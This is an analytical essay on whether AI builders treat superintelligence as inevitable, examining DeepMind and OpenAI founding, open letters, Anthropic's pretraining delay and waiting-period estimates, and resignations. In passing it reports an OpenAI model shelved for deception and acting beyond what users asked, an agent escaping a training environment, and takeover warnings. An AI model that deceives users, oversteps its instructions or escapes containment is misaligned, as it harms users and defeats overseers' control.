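The experiment would have to be large. If about 45 per cent of people would take some action anyway, each group would need roughly 1,500 members for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. Detecting a change of three points would take about 4,300 per group.

Testing AI researchers might be easier than it sounds. If O'Donovan and colleagues had shown each of their 4,260 respondents one of the three texts before asking how fast AI should develop, the groups of 1,420 would have been large enough to detect a difference of about five points. A low response rate would matter less than in a poll, because the texts would still have been assigned at random even if the people who replied didn't represent the profession.

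Reading a single text only weakly reproduces the experience of working for years among people who think AGI is inevitable. Training programmes for new AI researchers could run a longer test by giving half of each class readings that present AGI as inevitable and the other half readings about technologies that people held back. The organisers could survey both halves a year later and record which jobs they had taken.

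## What AI companies and researchers have done

Some people who build AI founded companies to develop a technology they feared, and some later delayed a model or resigned. Experiments can only imitate such choices, which can be better evidence of belief than survey answers, especially when people give something up to make them. But money, rivalry, regulation and reputation often explain the same choices.

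A company's action is evidence that it sincerely fears superintelligence only if a company with that fear is more likely to take the action than one that only wants to look careful. Suppose the first kind of company has a 60 per cent chance of delaying a model in a given year, and the second has a 30 per cent chance. A delay then doubles the odds that the company's fear is sincere.

### Why the founders built what they feared

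DeepMind's founders took singularity ideas seriously from the start, and the movement around those ideas helped them raise money. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a year after he co-founded the company, Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". His co-founder Demis Hassabis has described using the 2010 Singularity Summit to approach the investor Peter Thiel, who had funded the Singularity Institute. Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first backers.

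The claim that AI is inevitable played a direct part in the founding of OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May he emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

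Altman did not write the email for the public, so it is better evidence of his beliefs than a speech would be. But he was trying to persuade a rich man who already feared Google's lead, and he may have chosen the argument most likely to work. Money is a weak explanation for the decision in 2015, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and only added a for-profit arm in 2019. Altman also treated some things as undecided in the email, since he thought it mattered who built AI first and promised to support regulation.

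The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives a conditional reason for developing AI. It describes the company's position as a calculated bet: "If powerful AI is coming regardless", developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. It does not assert this premise, though the bet makes little sense to anyone who rejects it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was less guarded that month. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that creating powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", and that even slowing it substantially was untenable.

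By November, Amodei was emphasising choice in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he helped found Anthropic because the size of AI's risks depends on what builders and governments do. Anthropic would adopt careful practices, and competition for staff and customers would push other companies to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. His January and November claims are compatible because people may be able to make even an inevitable technology less dangerous.

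Anthropic's record alone cannot show whether the bet worked, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall.

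### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity", published in June 2025, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He draws on all three versions of the hypothesis. The event horizon is Vinge's image, although Altman predicts what lies beyond it, including systems that produce new insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. He calls AI's help with AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Like Kurzweil, he describes progress as one smooth exponential curve.

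Altman's forecast for 2026 was right, since AI has proved new theorems. He opens his essay by saying that we are past the event horizon, which implies that it is too late to turn back, because nothing that crosses an event horizon can return. Later in the essay, he leaves more for people to decide. He wants them to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

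OpenAI announced an investment round of up to $40 billion ten weeks before Altman's essay appeared. An essay that makes superintelligence sound close and harmless is useful to a company that needs to reassure investors, so commercial interest may explain the cheerful tone. But Altman had already believed for at least ten years that nobody could stop AI.

### Open letters and a statement by lab employees

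In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading lab announced a pause.

The request made sense only if labs or governments could choose to slow down. Not every signer necessarily thought they would, because signing takes little effort and can simply register a protest. Rivalry could also explain some signatures. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and a latecomer gains if the leaders stop. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about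 alignment. This objection concerns the timing of a pause, not whether one was possible.

In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. Bengio and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Most of the signatories have no AI company to protect, so commercial rivalry is a poor explanation for their support.

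Employees of frontier labs made a more cautious request in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which 1,386 of them eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They accepted much of the argument from competition, including that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but rejected the conclusion that nobody can do anything.

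The signers were not a random sample of lab staff, and signing was less risky because they asked for help from the government rather than restraint from their employers. OpenAI's response, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not commit the company to anything at the time. In it, the company said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

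### OpenAI shelves a model

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave two reasons: the model showed high levels of deception, and it went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading company can hold back a finished model while racing its competitors. It is weaker evidence of a fear of superintelligence, because a company with no interest in the singularity might also withdraw a model that deceives its users, to avoid lawsuits and angry customers. OpenAI also had other models to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, notes that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models only a week before.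 GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Good publicity seems a less likely motive, since OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time that month, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. A halt in training is more relevant to agency than a cancelled release, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. OpenAI says the halt came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. But any company would have had reason to stop and investigate after such a serious failure.

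### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files that contain what it has learned. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees also moved from making models more capable to projects such as alignment.

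Amodei had explained his change of mind in September. He wrote that AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. This reason is close to the argument for an intelligence explosion. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. In 2026 Amodei wanted to slow down partly because he believed AI had begun to accelerate itself, whereas Altman had seen AI as unstoppable in 2015 and treated that as a reason to build it sooner.

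He still presents the outcome as fixed in at least one respect, calling it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development. Only the claim that stopping is infeasible concerns whether people are able to stop. He supports the claim that it is undesirable by pointing to AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so he thinks at least one company is free to stop.

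In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) points to rival explanations: Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Rules that slow everyone equally preserve the leader's advantage. That could explain why Amodei wants legislation, but a delay by Anthropic alone lets its competitors catch up.

Investors did not seem to regard the delay as a great sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence about the effect of the delay, since other news may have moved the price. Amodei also could not be sure in advance how investors would react.

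A wish for lenient regulation is a weaker explanation. Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and does not want compliance to protect AI companies from liability. A company mainly seeking light regulation would be unlikely to take either position. But a reputation for caution helps Anthropic recruit, as Amodei says, so belief and self-interest may have coincided.

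### How much time one lab can buy

The six-week delay may make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

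Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period after it trains a new frontier model, during which it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would initially require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how such a requirement would affect the arrival of superintelligence.

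| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

A repeated wait has a larger effect than a single late start because it applies to every generation of models. The effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model for theirs. Both assume the wait continues throughout the period, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

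In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise grossly inadequate. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

Anthropic postponed one training run and kept working, so the figure of 2 to 3 days is not the longest delay one lab could cause. If the leading lab stopped all its research, the second would reach the same point after closing the gap between them. Amodei estimates that gap at no more than a few months for most US companies, and the US lead over China at 6 to 12 months at most. One lab could therefore directly delay AI progress by perhaps a few months, and all US labs together by perhaps a year. Followers might take longer without a leader to copy.

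Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so he wants a pause followed by negotiations with China. The AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's position is that people can slow superintelligence down but cannot prevent it.

One lab may have more influence through its example than through its own delay, judging by the calculation with ten labs. The figure of 2 to 3 days does not include that effect. To measure it, researchers would have to find out whether other companies delayed models because Anthropic did.

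### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure.

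In 2021 Altman called the coming future unstoppable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman instead describe "deliberate choices" about what kind of world to build. They write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, though they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

The proposal has required little of OpenAI so far. Constantin points out that it includes no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious labs would be left behind. Shared rules are a sensible answer to competition, but calling for them also allows a company to support restraint in public while waiting for everyone else to agree. The proposal may also have helped OpenAI's reputation, since it came two months after the company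 shelved a model. Accepting a limit that stopped OpenAI from using a model it had already built would be stronger evidence of belief.

### Resigning and staying

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Resigning usually means giving up pay and perhaps shares, so it is stronger evidence of conviction than a signature. It does not necessarily show a strong belief that one can influence what happens, because people also resign to avoid taking part in something they cannot stop.

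The newsletter reports that public attention to AI risk surged after the resignation. The resignation was probably not the only cause, since Amodei's first essay appeared in the same month and the Hugging Face incident was still recent.

On 8 October Bengio published an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". A single resignation may achieve little if the employee is replaced, but a company might struggle to replace many experienced safety researchers who left together. LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded that develops safer AI, could benefit from hiring them. Recruitment is unlikely to be his main motive, since he signed the pause letter two years before he founded LawZero.

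The argument for staying at an AI company resembles Anthropic's reason for existing, which is that if the company will build the models anyway, careful people should help build them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, but considers current models low-risk. Someone with those views could reasonably stay to work on the problem before more dangerous models arrive. Staff can also influence a company from inside, as when OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its tests. But salaries and shares give employees a reason to find the argument for staying convincing, and safety work that makes a model more reliable can also help the company sell it.

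Which choice does more good depends on who would replace the person and whether managers listen to objections, and few people outside the companies can judge either.

Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with a normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." This applies the argument from competition to his own career. His remark suggests that believing a development was inevitable can ease regret about having worked on it, though one person's account cannot show how often this happens.

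### The warnings of November 2026 and a government's response

Forbes Australia reported two warnings from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton said superintelligence was closer than expected and that people did not know how to control it.

Neither Christiano nor Hinton presented a takeover as certain. Christiano attributed the risk to training that rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, which developers could change. Hinton described current knowledge, which research could improve. He had also signed the 2025 call for a ban, so he evidently thought one was worth trying. Still, listeners could easily interpret a three-year period as a countdown.

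Both men are known for warning about AI, so further warnings fit their reputations. But Hinton's warnings also cast doubt on the value of his life's work, which makes self-promotion a less convincing explanation for them.

On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech his office published, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin to improve itself without human direction, which is the central idea of the intelligence explosion. He argued that governments should act before that happens. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

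The call was politically convenient. Stone's survey had found that most British adults already wanted stronger AI laws, and a summit gives a prime minister international attention. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee asked for a bill in September. Principles cost companies less than a law would. But he may also believe that rules in one medium-sized country would achieve little while development continued elsewhere. If the G20 fails to agree on a compact, his decision about a British bill will better show how much he thinks one country can do.
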